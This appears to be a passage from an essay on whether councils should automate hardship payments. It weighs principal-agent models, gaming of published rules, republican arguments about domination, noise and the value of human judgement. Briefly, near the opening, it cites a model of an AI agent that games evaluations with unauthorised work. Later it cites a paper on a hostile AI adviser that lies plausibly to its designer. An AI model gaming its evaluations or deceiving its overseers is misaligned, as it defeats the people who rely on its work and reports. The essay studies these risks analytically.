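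Replacing the employee with software may not avoid the problem. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. For example, the agent might use capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software the firm wanted.

The multitask model also supports some limits on discretion. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that restrictions can substitute for incentives, and that an employer should restrict staff most where their performance is hardest to measure. Holmstrom therefore defends bureaucratic rules as part of the solution to incentive problems, and complains that people too often overlook this purpose. This is a good argument for rules in public offices, where performance is often very hard to measure. But the restrictions in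 the model apply to private activities during working hours, such as a second job, and an agency can ban those without restricting how an officer judges a claim.

They also suggest dividing the work so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. A council could adapt this by having software check identity and income while an officer on a fixed salary judges how urgent the need is.

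### When claimants respond to the rule

The delegation model leaves out how claimants may change their behaviour once they know what the council rewards. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, usually concerns this kind of response. The essay on *Dune* illustrated the law with a test that every programmer had learned to pass.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a mathematical model of how people game a decision rule. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to select pupils, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

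The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant sees the rule and can change his features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features if that gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify him correctly by his original features, so it has to anticipate his response when it writes the rule.

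Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get a child in. If the school announces a threshold of 50, it will also admit children from homes that started with as few as 11. If it announces 90, only families that start with at least 51 will reach it. The school then gets the children it wanted, but a family that started with 51 books has to buy 39 useless ones. This correction assumes that books are equally affordable for everyone. If some families can afford them more easily, the school will partly be selecting for wealth.

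Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when costs have a fairly simple structure. For general costs, even approximating the optimal rule is computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. The model assumes that people always find their best response, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues for a more realistic account of behavior. If some families do not calculate so carefully, a school that raised its threshold to 90 might reject qualified children whose parents never thought of buying books.

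Hardt and colleagues reject secrecy as a defence because rules leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that disclosure is less dangerous than agencies suggest. Gaming makes people look more eligible than they are, so someone who responds to a published rule by becoming more eligible, or by correcting an error in his record, is not gaming it. The council could announce that it gives priority to households with a disabled child, since parents are unlikely to have one in order to qualify. It should worry more about announcing priority for people with three months of unpaid rent, because some tenants might stop paying to qualify.

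*The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (Slee, 2019) links people's incentive to adapt to a system to how difficult or expensive it is to change an input, how far the input affects the output, and how much the output matters. A pilot project may hide the problem, Slee notes, because people have little reason to adapt until the system decides something important to them. He also gives an example of data becoming more accurate once they had fewer consequences. In 1927, Dutch authorities separated the cause of death reported for statistics from the one on the public death certificate. Recorded deaths from syphilis and suicide in Amsterdam then rose considerably, because doctors could report them without hurting the family.

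*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (2025) considers people who change their behaviour because they expect an algorithm to classify them. It shows that the most accurate rule can reverse the usual threshold, because doing so changes how common the behaviour is and so makes it easier to predict. A designer who aims only for accuracy might therefore get less of the behaviour that the rule was supposed to encourage.

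If claimants in the hardship model learned to game their forms, and the share of variance that the machine explained fell from 70 to 60 per cent, its loss would rise from 0.025 to 0.033. The capped officer with b = 0.2, whose loss is 0.029, would then be the better choice. But this comparison favours the officer, because the model assumes that she always sees the true θ, and real claimants can deceive officers too.

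### The monitor and the designer are agents too

The simplest delegation models assume that whoever enforces a cap or writes an automated rule has the same interests as the principal. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. In their model, an officer buys goods for a public body and an auditor has to approve the purchase. Either may push up the price for private benefit. The more rules there are, the more the auditor's preferences affect the price, because he decides whether the officer has complied.

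Giving the officer more autonomy therefore lowers prices only if the auditor is self-serving enough compared with her. A bonus for the officer, by contrast, lowers prices only if the auditor is reasonably honest, because otherwise the officer has too little control over the price to earn it. The model supports strict rules where auditors are better motivated than front-line staff. In the researchers' trial in Punjab, Pakistan, prices fell by 9 per cent when officers got more autonomy.

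A similar calculation applies if the designer of the council's machine wants to please the finance department and makes the model pay everyone 100 euros too little. This adds 0.1², or 0.010, to the machine's loss, raising it from 0.025 to 0.035. If he instead set the officer's cap 100 euros too low, at 700, her loss would rise only from 0.029 to 0.032, because the cap does not bind in every case. The capped officer would then do better than the machine, which had the lower loss when its designer was honest. An auditor might detect a uniform reduction of 100 euros more easily than an officer's varying favours, but only if the council employs an auditor who knows what the payments should have been.

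A designer can also gain influence without making the final decision. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still signs every decision. Slee describes how firms that own ranking and rating algorithms come to govern the people who use them. To keep the algorithm accurate, a firm has to decide which attempts to improve a score are legitimate, and it may be tempted to decide in its own favour.

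The AI system may also be an agent with its own aims. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), a designer does not know whether an AI adviser aims to help or harm, and a hostile adviser can lie as long as its reports remain plausible. The paper studies how the designer can limit the damage by restricting the adviser's information and discretion, a remedy much like the one Holmstrom proposed for people.

### How much moral hazard to accept

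In the basic model, the council can eliminate moral hazard by paying everyone 500 euros. But if the officer's bias is below 0.5, the council does better to leave her some freedom, even though she uses it to overpay. With a good machine, the council should tolerate less bias, but still some as long as the officer knows something useful that the machine does not. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about delegating to AI. Delegating every kind of decision requires almost perfect agreement in values, but delegating particular kinds can be rational even if the AI is moderately misaligned, provided it is sufficiently more accurate or more capable. The models imply that the optimal level of moral hazard is usually above zero. They don't justify leaving an officer unsupervised, since in the basic example a cap beats full discretion at every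 positive level of bias.

This conclusion depends on how well the officer knows each case. If she misjudged cases by a typical 100 euros in either direction, the loss from full discretion would rise by 0.010. At b = 0.2, it would be 0.050, twice the loss from the machine. The conclusion also depends on the form of her bias. Holmstrom's officer overpays everyone by the same amount, which a cap restrains. Another officer might overpay her cousins and underpay people from certain neighborhoods, and a cap does nothing for the people she underpays. The council would also need a minimum payment, and the two limits together might leave her little to decide.

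The council also has to know b, at least roughly, although officers have good reason to conceal it. It must be able to enforce the cap, whereas the Boston Housing Authority could not enforce the limits it set on its staff. And the council itself has to want the right payment. If it would rather save money than help its residents, a generous officer may choose a payment closer to θ than the council would.

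Finally, the loss in these models measures only the size of an error, so overpaying a cousin by 200 euros counts the same as an honest mistake of 200 euros. Someone who thinks self-serving decisions are worse can add a penalty for them, and even a small penalty can change the choice. At b = 0.2, combining the officer with the machine lowers the loss by only about 0.006 compared with the machine alone. If the council valued freedom from her bias at more than that per claim, it should let the machine decide.

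## The moral case for taking human motives out of decisions

The delegation models leave out one possible harm of discretion. Even if the hardship officer pays every claimant the right amount, each still depends on her goodwill. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) consider this dependence bad in itself and argue that governments can reduce it by automating the administration of the law.

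The moral case starts from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy (unconnected with the American party) whose best-known living defender is Philip Pettit. Republicans hold that a person is unfree as long as someone else has the power to interfere with him at will, whether or not they use it. They call this condition domination, and its absence non-domination. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master could whip him at any time but leaves him alone. Republicans consider this slave unfree. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, he would be largely free, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, he would become freer still as he learned to please his master.

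### From the rule of law to automation

Sparks and Jayaram take three conditions for domination from Pettit: there is an agent, the agent can intentionally interfere in someone's choices, and nobody controls how the agent uses that power. The rule of law reduces domination by controlling officials. But an official still has to decide what a vague phrase in a law means and whether it fits the case, and to that extent the citizen depends on the official's will. They argue that an automated system has no will, so putting one in the official's place ends this dependence. Anyone who values the rule of law as a protection against domination therefore has a reason to favour automation, which Sparks and Jayaram see as a more complete form of the same ideal.

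Sparks and Jayaram make a parallel argument about equality. Social egalitarians object to some people ranking above others, and an official with power over citizens looks like a superior. The rule of law helps only if the official interprets the rules in good faith. Software may misinterpret a rule, but it has no private ends to serve by doing so. Sparks and Jayaram also cite the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in old laws because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. They think machines cannot be social superiors either.

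Neither argument assumes that officials behave badly. In the delegation models, an officer with no bias causes no loss. On the republican view, she can dominate the man with the broken heating even if she is fair, because he still has reason to be careful about what he says to her, so evidence that officers seldom abuse their power would not refute that view.

Pettit himself accepts discretion if people can contest decisions and have abuses punished, the official is trustworthy by local standards, citizens have equal influence over the laws that bind her, and those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply with the example of a rule that lets police search people on "reasonable suspicion". They suppose that the rule meets all of Pettit's conditions, but argue that the phrase is so vague that the authorities will often defer to the police, which leaves citizens at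 an officer's mercy. But if the authorities simply defer, citizens cannot really contest the search. The example therefore shows more that Pettit's conditions are hard to meet, which Sparks and Jayaram also argue, than that they are inadequate.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also denies that freedom requires complete protection. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and they may pass it even if others can impose fairly trivial penalties on them. An officer who can refuse a claimant 1,000 euros gives him a reason to flatter her. If she could only adjust a standard payment by 20 euros, he would have little reason to do so. The republican argument therefore supports limits on discretion, but narrow discretion might satisfy it nearly as well as full automation.

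### Noise and faithful agents

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends algorithms on different grounds. In a talk for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he presented his work with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on noise, or unwanted variation between judgements. A bathroom scale that always reads six pounds too high is biased, while one that reads too high on some days and too low on others is noisy. When Kahneman asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums, they disagreed far more than the company's executives had predicted.

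Some noise comes from mood, as when a judge is more lenient after his football team wins. Some comes from certain judges being harsher than others overall. The largest part, according to Sunstein, comes from judges treating types of cases differently. One judge may be severe on car theft and mild on financial crime, while a colleague does the opposite. A fixed algorithm removes all three kinds of noise because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

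Noise in honest decisions can hide moral hazard. If the hardship officer's honest payments vary by 200 euros from one day to the next, an auditor will struggle to notice when the officer adds 200 euros to her cousin's payment.

Sunstein accepts that consistency is not enough. A rule that gave everyone convicted of a certain crime five years in prison would contain no noise, but would often be wrong. In reply, the philosopher Ruth Chang argued that people cannot identify noise without first deciding which differences between cases matter. A parent who keeps a teenager at home while Covid is spreading, and lets him go out three weeks later when cases have fallen, is not being inconsistent. A judge who treats two similar defendants differently may know that one has informed on his gang and would be in danger on the street. Chang's argument is a good warning against treating all variation as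 error, though nobody thinks a football result should affect a sentence.

*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) comes closer to the economics of moral hazard, arguing that algorithms may be more faithful agents of elected bodies than officials are. A legislature that relies on thousands of officials must expect some of them to shirk, take bribes or favour the industries they regulate, whereas an algorithm optimises the objective that its designers set. Like Mökander and Schroeder, Coglianese sees an advantage in having to state the objective precisely. He cites a 2011 study of American disability benefits. Among the fifteen most active judges in one office, the share of claims granted ranged from under 10 per cent to over 90 per cent. Congress can hardly have intended such different rates unless the judges' cases differed enormously.

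### The designer's will

Coglianese's argument requires that the designers be accountable to the public and set objectives that do not serve themselves. Sparks and Jayaram arrive at a similar condition when they consider the objection that an automated system only transmits its owner's will. They concede this for a bank that approves loans by algorithm. Its customers did not choose the bank's officials, cannot contest the decisions and have not accepted the reasons behind them, so the system merely encodes the bankers' interests. A government system could be different if the people's representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and it gave weight only to factors that everyone could accept. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the companies behind advertising and social media algorithms already dominate users. He regards his argument as complementary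 to Sparks and Jayaram's because of their concession about the bank.

Pettit accepts human discretion under nearly the same conditions. If a council can meet them for its software, it may also be able to meet them for its officers. The choice would then depend partly on which is easier to control.

Sparks and Jayaram also reply that even a self-serving designer has to decide in general and in advance. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who observes that once powerful people bind themselves to public rules, everyone else knows where they stand and no longer has to curry favour. Pettit distinguishes the state's discriminatory power, to treat like cases differently, from what he calls its discretionary power, to choose which uniform laws to impose. An automated rule can greatly reduce discriminatory power, because its designer does not know the claimants. But automation does not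 limit the designer's discretionary power, for example to set the threshold for an urgent bill at fourteen days.

Pettit relies on elections, courts and public protest to control this kind of power, and proposes a "tough-luck test". People who lose from a decision, such as residents who get a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think they were merely unlucky, not victims of official hostility. A claimant whose bill is due on the fifteenth day could think so if councillors had debated the threshold in public, but would have less reason to if a contractor had picked it without any councillor knowing.

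An automated rule doesn't even reduce the power to discriminate if its designer can secretly change the rule for one person. For Pettit, a person dominates others if he has the power to interfere with them and knows he has it, however unlikely he is to use it. A designer with unsupervised access to the code would therefore dominate claimants even if he never changed it.

The premise that software has no will is also less secure than it was in 2022. In a footnote on whether people can blame machines, Sparks and Jayaram set aside the possibility of advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they consider remote. Pettit now defines an agent as a system that can pursue a goal reliably in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He has people and groups in mind, but an AI system that makes its own plans seems to fit the definition. He also requires anyone who dominates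 to be aware of their power, and it is harder to say whether such a system meets that condition. Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* already uses Pettit's account to argue that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens. People who accept the republican argument thus have a reason to prefer a fixed table of payments to an AI agent told to relieve hardship.

### Being judged by an equal

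Some republicans think domination does not require anyone's will. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but he would face effective punishment for attacking a man, so in Gädeke's view only the women suffer domination. On this account, the problem is unequal standing, which rules alone can create. Sparks and Jayaram respond that automation also promotes equality. This works for the inequality between citizens and officials, but not where the rule itself gives some people a lower status, as in a caste system run by computer.

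Sparks and Jayaram also question whether equality consists only in having no superior. They expect anyone who imagines being sent to prison by a machine to feel uneasy, even if the sentence is just, and they look for an explanation. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson proposed that judge and defendant should be able to see that their roles might have been reversed, which is impossible with a machine. Sparks and Jayaram find this insufficient, because a society could choose its lifetime rulers at random in childhood, so that anyone might have become one, and still not be democratic.

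One suggestion is that equality may require people to answer to each other. An official judges a citizen, but the citizen can blame or resent her in return, and she can feel that blame or resentment, so each is vulnerable to the other. People can criticise a machine, but it makes little sense to resent one, and its designer can often say that he did not foresee the case.

Sparks and Jayaram think mutual blame may be necessary for equality but is clearly not sufficient, because many deeply unequal marriages have contained plenty of it. They add that being able to complain about a machine may be enough, since society is not a marriage. So they conclude only that republicans and egalitarians have strong reasons to support automation, though other reasons might outweigh them. The relationship they describe also seems rare in practice. If the man with the broken heating expects to need the officer's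 help again next winter, he will probably hide his resentment. To blame her openly, he would need some of the independence from her that automation is meant to give him.

### Rules without reasons

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes two meanings of "arbitrary": inconsistent, and lacking good reasons. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent, but shoe colour does not help him win races. Software can make decisions consistent without giving them better reasons. The chapter describes an automated assessment for home care that asked whether applicants had any foot problems, and an assessor who recorded none for an amputee.

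When republicans call power arbitrary, they mean that it is uncontrolled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two accounts of what control requires. The first requires only that effective, publicly known rules constrain those in power. Under this account, a council could pay claimants by shoe colour without dominating them if it published the rule and kept to it. The second requires that the people affected have some control themselves, directly or indirectly, so the council would also have to give them a real say in the rule. A model that nobody can explain does badly on both accounts, because claimants do not know the rule and cannot easily challenge it.

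Coglianese thinks an agency need only explain its algorithm in general terms. An agency that fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that its thermometer works, but need not explain how. Similarly, he argues, an agency can describe an algorithm's objective and show that the algorithm meets it at least as well as the existing process. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) sets a higher standard, under which those who govern must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's warning that agencies lose their claim to authority if automation lets them avoid giving reasons, hearing the public and facing review.

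The higher standard seems right for the hardship fund because the council has no independent measure of who needs money most, whereas inspectors can check one thermometer against another. Testing a model against past payments would show only how far it agreed with the officers whose judgement the council distrusts.

### One rule everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, which focuses on employers and lenders, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an isolated decision made for no good reason seldom wrongs anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good candidates, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues her own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. Criminal courts owe defendants accuracy, and an employer who has announced her criteria may have to follow them because applicants relied on them. Racial discrimination is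 wrong whether or not it is efficient. Their argument also applies poorly to governments, which often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis, partly because citizens cannot turn to a competing government.

The position changes when many employers use the same system. Creel and Hellman report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening firm, HireVue. They imagine a system that learns to reject all Williams College graduates because the few in its training data happened to be terrible employees. A good applicant from Williams can go elsewhere if only one employer uses the system, but she may find no work in her field if most do. Competition between software firms may not help her, because systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. For Creel and Hellman, the wrong is shutting someone out of so many opportunities without adequate justification,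 which an arbitrary criterion does not provide.

The argument from non-domination does not always cover this harm. Perhaps nobody intended to exclude her or even knows that the system does, so by Pettit's definition nobody is necessarily dominating her. Sunstein wants to eliminate noise, but noise would have protected her, because a hundred hiring managers with different prejudices would have given her a hundred chances.

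Creel and Hellman propose restoring some of that variation. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Alice, and another finds all except Juan. If every employer uses the model that misses Alice, she is never shortlisted. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each applicant, Alice has an even chance of being shortlisted each time, and the chance that five employers all reject her is 1 in 32. Employers do no worse on average, since they still find nine of the ten.

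A lottery between models gives no one discretion, so people who distrust officials can accept it. But it works only if a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. The city has only one hardship fund, so a lottery there would treat similar claimants differently, and the unlucky ones would need an appeal.

### What the council could still claim

The republican argument identifies a benefit that the delegation models omit, though it does not show that automation ends domination. If the council publishes a rule that it can defend, that claimants can challenge, and that nobody can secretly alter for one person, the man with the broken heating no longer has to please an officer. That has some value even if the officer was always fair. An opaque model bought from a contractor might reduce noise just as much, but it would leave him dependent on people he cannot identify.

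To include this benefit in the delegation model, the council would have to add a penalty that rises with how much the officer can give or withhold. The penalty would apply even if her bias were zero, meaning she wanted exactly what the council wanted, so the council might still narrow the range of payments she could choose.

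## The moral case for a human who can judge and answer

Narrowing the officer's power makes claimants less dependent on her, but it also stops her from helping people whom the rule does not fit. Suppose the council adopts its table, which pays low-income households with two children 450 euros for a broken heater. In February, a grandmother on a small pension applies. Her daughter went into hospital last week, so her two young grandchildren are sleeping in her unheated flat. They are still registered at their mother's address, so the software finds no children in the household and refuses the claim. On the same day, it pays 450 euros to a family whose landlord has promised them a new heater by the weekend.

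Nobody acted from a bad motive in either case, but a critic could still make two different complaints. One is that the grandmother got the wrong answer, because no rule fits every case. The other is that no person decided her claim, and that some decisions wrong people unless a human takes responsibility for them. Better software might fix the first problem, but it would not fix the second.

### Cases the rule does not fit

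In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws have to be general, although on some matters no general statement is right every time. A sensible lawmaker provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle calls the correction of these errors equity, and he thinks a judge should make it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. He compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of a stone.

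By this test, an officer ought to pay the grandmother. The councillors asked about children because they wanted to keep children warm, and a registered address has nothing to do with that. The test also limits the officer, because she must follow the council's purpose and not her own sympathies. Paying a claimant because he is her cousin or because he wept would not be equity.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why careful drafting cannot remove the difficulty. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers an ordinary car, but people could reasonably disagree about a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this open texture and argued that it arises because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee.

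The council could supply some of the missing facts by adding lines to the table, such as one for heat pumps that run all day but leave the flat at 14 degrees. Aims that the council has not settled are harder to deal with. Suppose a man borrows 450 euros from a moneylender at a ruinous rate, has his heater repaired and then applies to the fund. His flat is warm, but he cannot repay the loan. Whether he should get the money depends on whether the fund exists to prevent cold or to prevent debt. The councillors never considered that question, so somebody now has to decide it.

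Hart thought rules were useful, since most cases are clear. His argument supports letting someone depart from the table in odd cases, but not going back to an officer who decides every claim as she thinks best.

Even a narrow power to make exceptions is open to abuse. The Boston housing staff favoured elderly white applicants partly by stretching the provisions for exceptions. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas defends equity, though he quotes Kant's description of it as "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Sunstein and his co-authors treat leeway as a source of noise, but Tasioulas replies that departing from a rule creates noise only if officials have no good reason to do so, or cannot reliably recognise such reasons. He is right in principle, but an example he takes from Sunstein and his co-authors suggests that officials can be very unreliable. In the American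 asylum system, which assigned cases to judges at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent.

### A command for every situation

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what a speed limit requires, but it may be too low on an empty road and too high on an icy one. A standard adjusts to the road, but drivers may not learn what it required until they are in court. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) predicts that lawmakers will no longer have to choose between the two, because they will state a goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, for all possible scenarios.

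According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, Montana once replaced its speed limit with a standard that required people to drive at a reasonable speed, and the state's supreme court struck down the law because drivers had too little notice of what they had to do. An app with data on the road, the weather and the time of day could predict what a court would consider reasonable and tell the driver.

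The hope for a legal code that covers every case is older than computers. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the ideal system, "if it were attainable", would be a code detailed enough to supply the just rule for every conceivable situation. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, finds the same hope behind current efforts to perfect the law with AI.

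Tailored commands could solve much of the problem of unforeseen facts. They would do little about unsettled aims, because the machine needs a goal before it can produce the catalogue. A state might be able to say how much extra driving time it would accept to prevent a death, and it could check the results against accident records. The councillors running the hardship fund would have to say how much debt is as bad as a week without heating, and they have no comparable records. The Montana app would also work only if judges had already decided similar cases.

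A learned system may not need a catalogue. A current language model could read the grandmother's letter, see that the children are living with her for now, and recommend the payment. When the purpose is this clear, Aristotle's argument still counts against fixed tables, but it no longer shows that the council needs a human official. The man with the loan is a harder case. A model could give a sensible answer for him too, but its choice between cold and debt would set policy for the city, and it would probably make the same choice for everyone in his position. An officer's choice would also set policy without a vote, but she would decide for one claimant at a time and could ask the councillors what they wanted. The council could have the software refer such cases to the councillors, provided the software can recognise them.

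The systems agencies have used give less reason for optimism. In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos uses cases of automated eligibility and sanctions to argue that tools built on statistical patterns can mishandle atypical people and obscure who is responsible.

Lucy argues that expecting algorithms to deliver certain, determinate answers in hard appeal court cases would mean replacing adjudication as lawyers know it, rather than improving it. That seems fair, but a reformer who thinks judges abuse their freedom in hard cases may want to replace that kind of adjudication.

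### Choices the legislature left open

Lawmakers sometimes leave a choice open on purpose. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, compares two of Vancouver's rules on dogs. The city issues a licence to any owner who supplies the required information and pays, and McCann sees no problem with software doing this. The city also has muzzle requirements for dogs with a known tendency to attack without provocation, and somebody has to judge which dogs those are. Canada's 1917 income tax law likewise set out a formula for the tax but let a minister decide what was a reasonable allowance for depreciation.

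A legislature that gives officials a choice like this expects them to make it. In common-law countries, an official who applies a rigid policy without considering the individual case "fetters" her discretion, and courts can overturn her decision. McCann argues that algorithms can have the same effect. Once a designer fixes the meaning of an open phrase, that meaning no longer develops through argument over real cases. McCann does not think an algorithm can exercise discretion itself, so an agency that uses one has to preserve discretion in the people and procedures around it.

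The claim that an algorithm contains only meanings programmed in advance describes a table better than it describes a current language model. But the legislature gave the choice to an official, so a manager still needs the legislature's permission to hand that choice to a model.

McCann's argument thus concerns who may take discretion away. If the council told its officer to relieve "serious hardship" as she saw fit, her manager should not quietly replace her with a table. If the council itself voted for the table, most of the objection would disappear. McCann accepts that an algorithm may do no harm in British Columbia's moose lottery, where the legislature has left officials nothing to decide. The argument is less persuasive where lawmakers chose a vague phrase only because they could not agree on a clear one.

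### Decisions that somebody owns

Tasioulas argues that the software could fail the people it judges even if it made no mistakes. He begins with a passage about doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. Even if his prescription is sound, the patient has had no part in the cure. The doctor who treats free citizens investigates the disease, talks to the patient and his friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas compares the slaves' doctor to a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of data.

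He deliberately uses a "thin" account of the rule of law, which favours machines. On this account the requirements are only formal, for example that laws should be clear and public and that officials should follow them when making decisions. Software does not get tired or take bribes, so it ought to be good at following the law. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would in principle let a machine replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges, however it reached its results.

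Tasioulas answers that the method matters too, because the rule of law exists to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A defendant who planned his conduct around the law should get a decision reached by applying the law, even if another method would give the same result. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. A system called Lex Machina can apparently predict American patent cases better than patent lawyers can, using details such as the names of the judges and law firms. It might be right every time without applying any patent law. A current language model can give legal reasons in plain words, which helps a defendant who wants to appeal. But Tasioulas would still ask whether those reasons produced the decision or the system composed them afterwards.

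Tasioulas also thinks someone should be answerable for the decision. A judge commits herself to the law and to her ruling, and the losing party can hold her to both. Volokh values a judge's sense of responsibility only as a means to good results, but Tasioulas thinks it is valuable in itself, and points out that people may want their day in court even when they expect to lose. The designers of a system are also answerable, but only diffusely, to everyone it affects, and none of them decided a particular defendant's case and stood behind the decision.

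Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes a similar argument about doctors as well as judges. She holds that a machine's decision can itself be an injustice, even if human experts agree that it is correct. Her argument starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which everyone deserves simply as a human moral agent. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, this respect requires a person who understands what the decision will do to that particular life and makes the decision her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she argues that an AI system cannot do it because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.

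She adds that a defendant deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people who resemble him. This is less convincing, because experienced judges also rely on what they have seen similar people do. Susienka's point about the decision-makers is stronger. Judges who have to impose a harsh sentence themselves have a reason to ask whether the law is right, and they may stop asking if a machine imposes it.

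Both philosophers assume that AI systems are not full moral agents. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines systems that act for moral reasons but are not conscious. He argues that humans should still make certain decisions, because such systems would lack feelings and have a different moral status from humans. This argument may be more durable, since it does not depend on machines reasoning badly.

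### Officials who give no real reasons

Real officials often fall short of these ideals. The hardship officer may refuse a man because she dislikes people from his part of town, and write "insufficient evidence" beside his name. Tasioulas considers the objection that a judge's mind can also be a black box and that published reasons are often rationalisations. He replies that it is at least possible for a human judge to give real reasons and answer for them, so people can reasonably hope that a judge will.

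The man she refused would get little from that possibility. He got a human decision but no honest explanation, and pretending to have considered his case may be more disrespectful than a machine's refusal. The argument therefore depends on hearings, appeals and other arrangements that make officials explain themselves. Where these work badly and moral hazard is common, the argument gives much less support to human decisions.

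Institutions also affect how much responsibility remains after a decision is automated. Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI does not inevitably dissolve responsibility in a bureaucracy, and that where it does, the cause is how people designed the structure. A council could name an official to answer for every automated refusal. But the official's signature would not be enough for Susienka, who cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning about "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to take the blame for a system they only partly control. To own a refusal in Susienka's sense, the official would have to examine the case and be free to decide otherwise.

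Claimants may also care more about the result than about a sympathetic hearing. If the officer decided seven claims in ten correctly and the software nine, the grandmother might well choose the software. Tasioulas leaves open how much weight answerability should have against better results, and expects the balance to differ from one use to another. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop people who have met biased officials from choosing an AI judge. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, prefers the algorithm herself, but reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know that the judge might make more errors.

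If people may choose a machine, Susienka's argument supports a right to a human decision more than a duty to have humans decide everything important. Her concern for decision-makers' moral capacities would remain, because judges could still get little practice if many people chose the machine.

### A mixture of officials

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that AI systems in government often act like indifferent street-level bureaucrats. Indifference, caregiving and enforcement are the three unhealthy attitudes that Zacka identified in his fieldwork among such officials. The LSE Review of Books (2018) describes indifferent officials as withdrawing behind rules that they present as inflexible and overlooking relevant differences between people. Like Schmitz and Bryson, Vredenburgh worries that AI systems can make the moral outlooks in an agency too uniform.

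A mixture of human officials has its own problems. Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* (2018) argues that public policy needs officials who stay attuned to several values at once, but that the pressure of daily work leads each of them to specialise in one. A claimant might therefore meet a caregiver on Monday and an enforcer on Tuesday. The mixture helps him if the two discuss his case or review each other's decisions. Otherwise it only makes the result depend on the day he came, and an indifferent machine could treat him better than the enforcer would. Vredenburgh's argument therefore matters most for large agencies whose staff talk to one another, and little for a fund with a single officer.

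### Speeding fines, hardship payments and prison

These arguments have little force against a camera that issues speeding fines. Speed is easy to measure, and a modest fine doesn't take away a driver's liberty or home. Some cases call for an exception, such as when the driver was taking a dying passenger to hospital or the traffic sign was missing, but an appeal can deal with them. The Dutch system went too far in refusing to consider missing signs, but that is a reason to improve appeals rather than to have an official decide every fine.

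Prison sentencing is at the other extreme, because defendants' circumstances vary enormously, the aims of punishment conflict, and a wrong decision can take away years of someone's life. The need for exceptions and the need for someone to answer for the decision both strongly favour a human judge. Susienka expects a right to a human decision to cover mainly matters of liberty, health and close relationships, and wants public debate to settle its limits.

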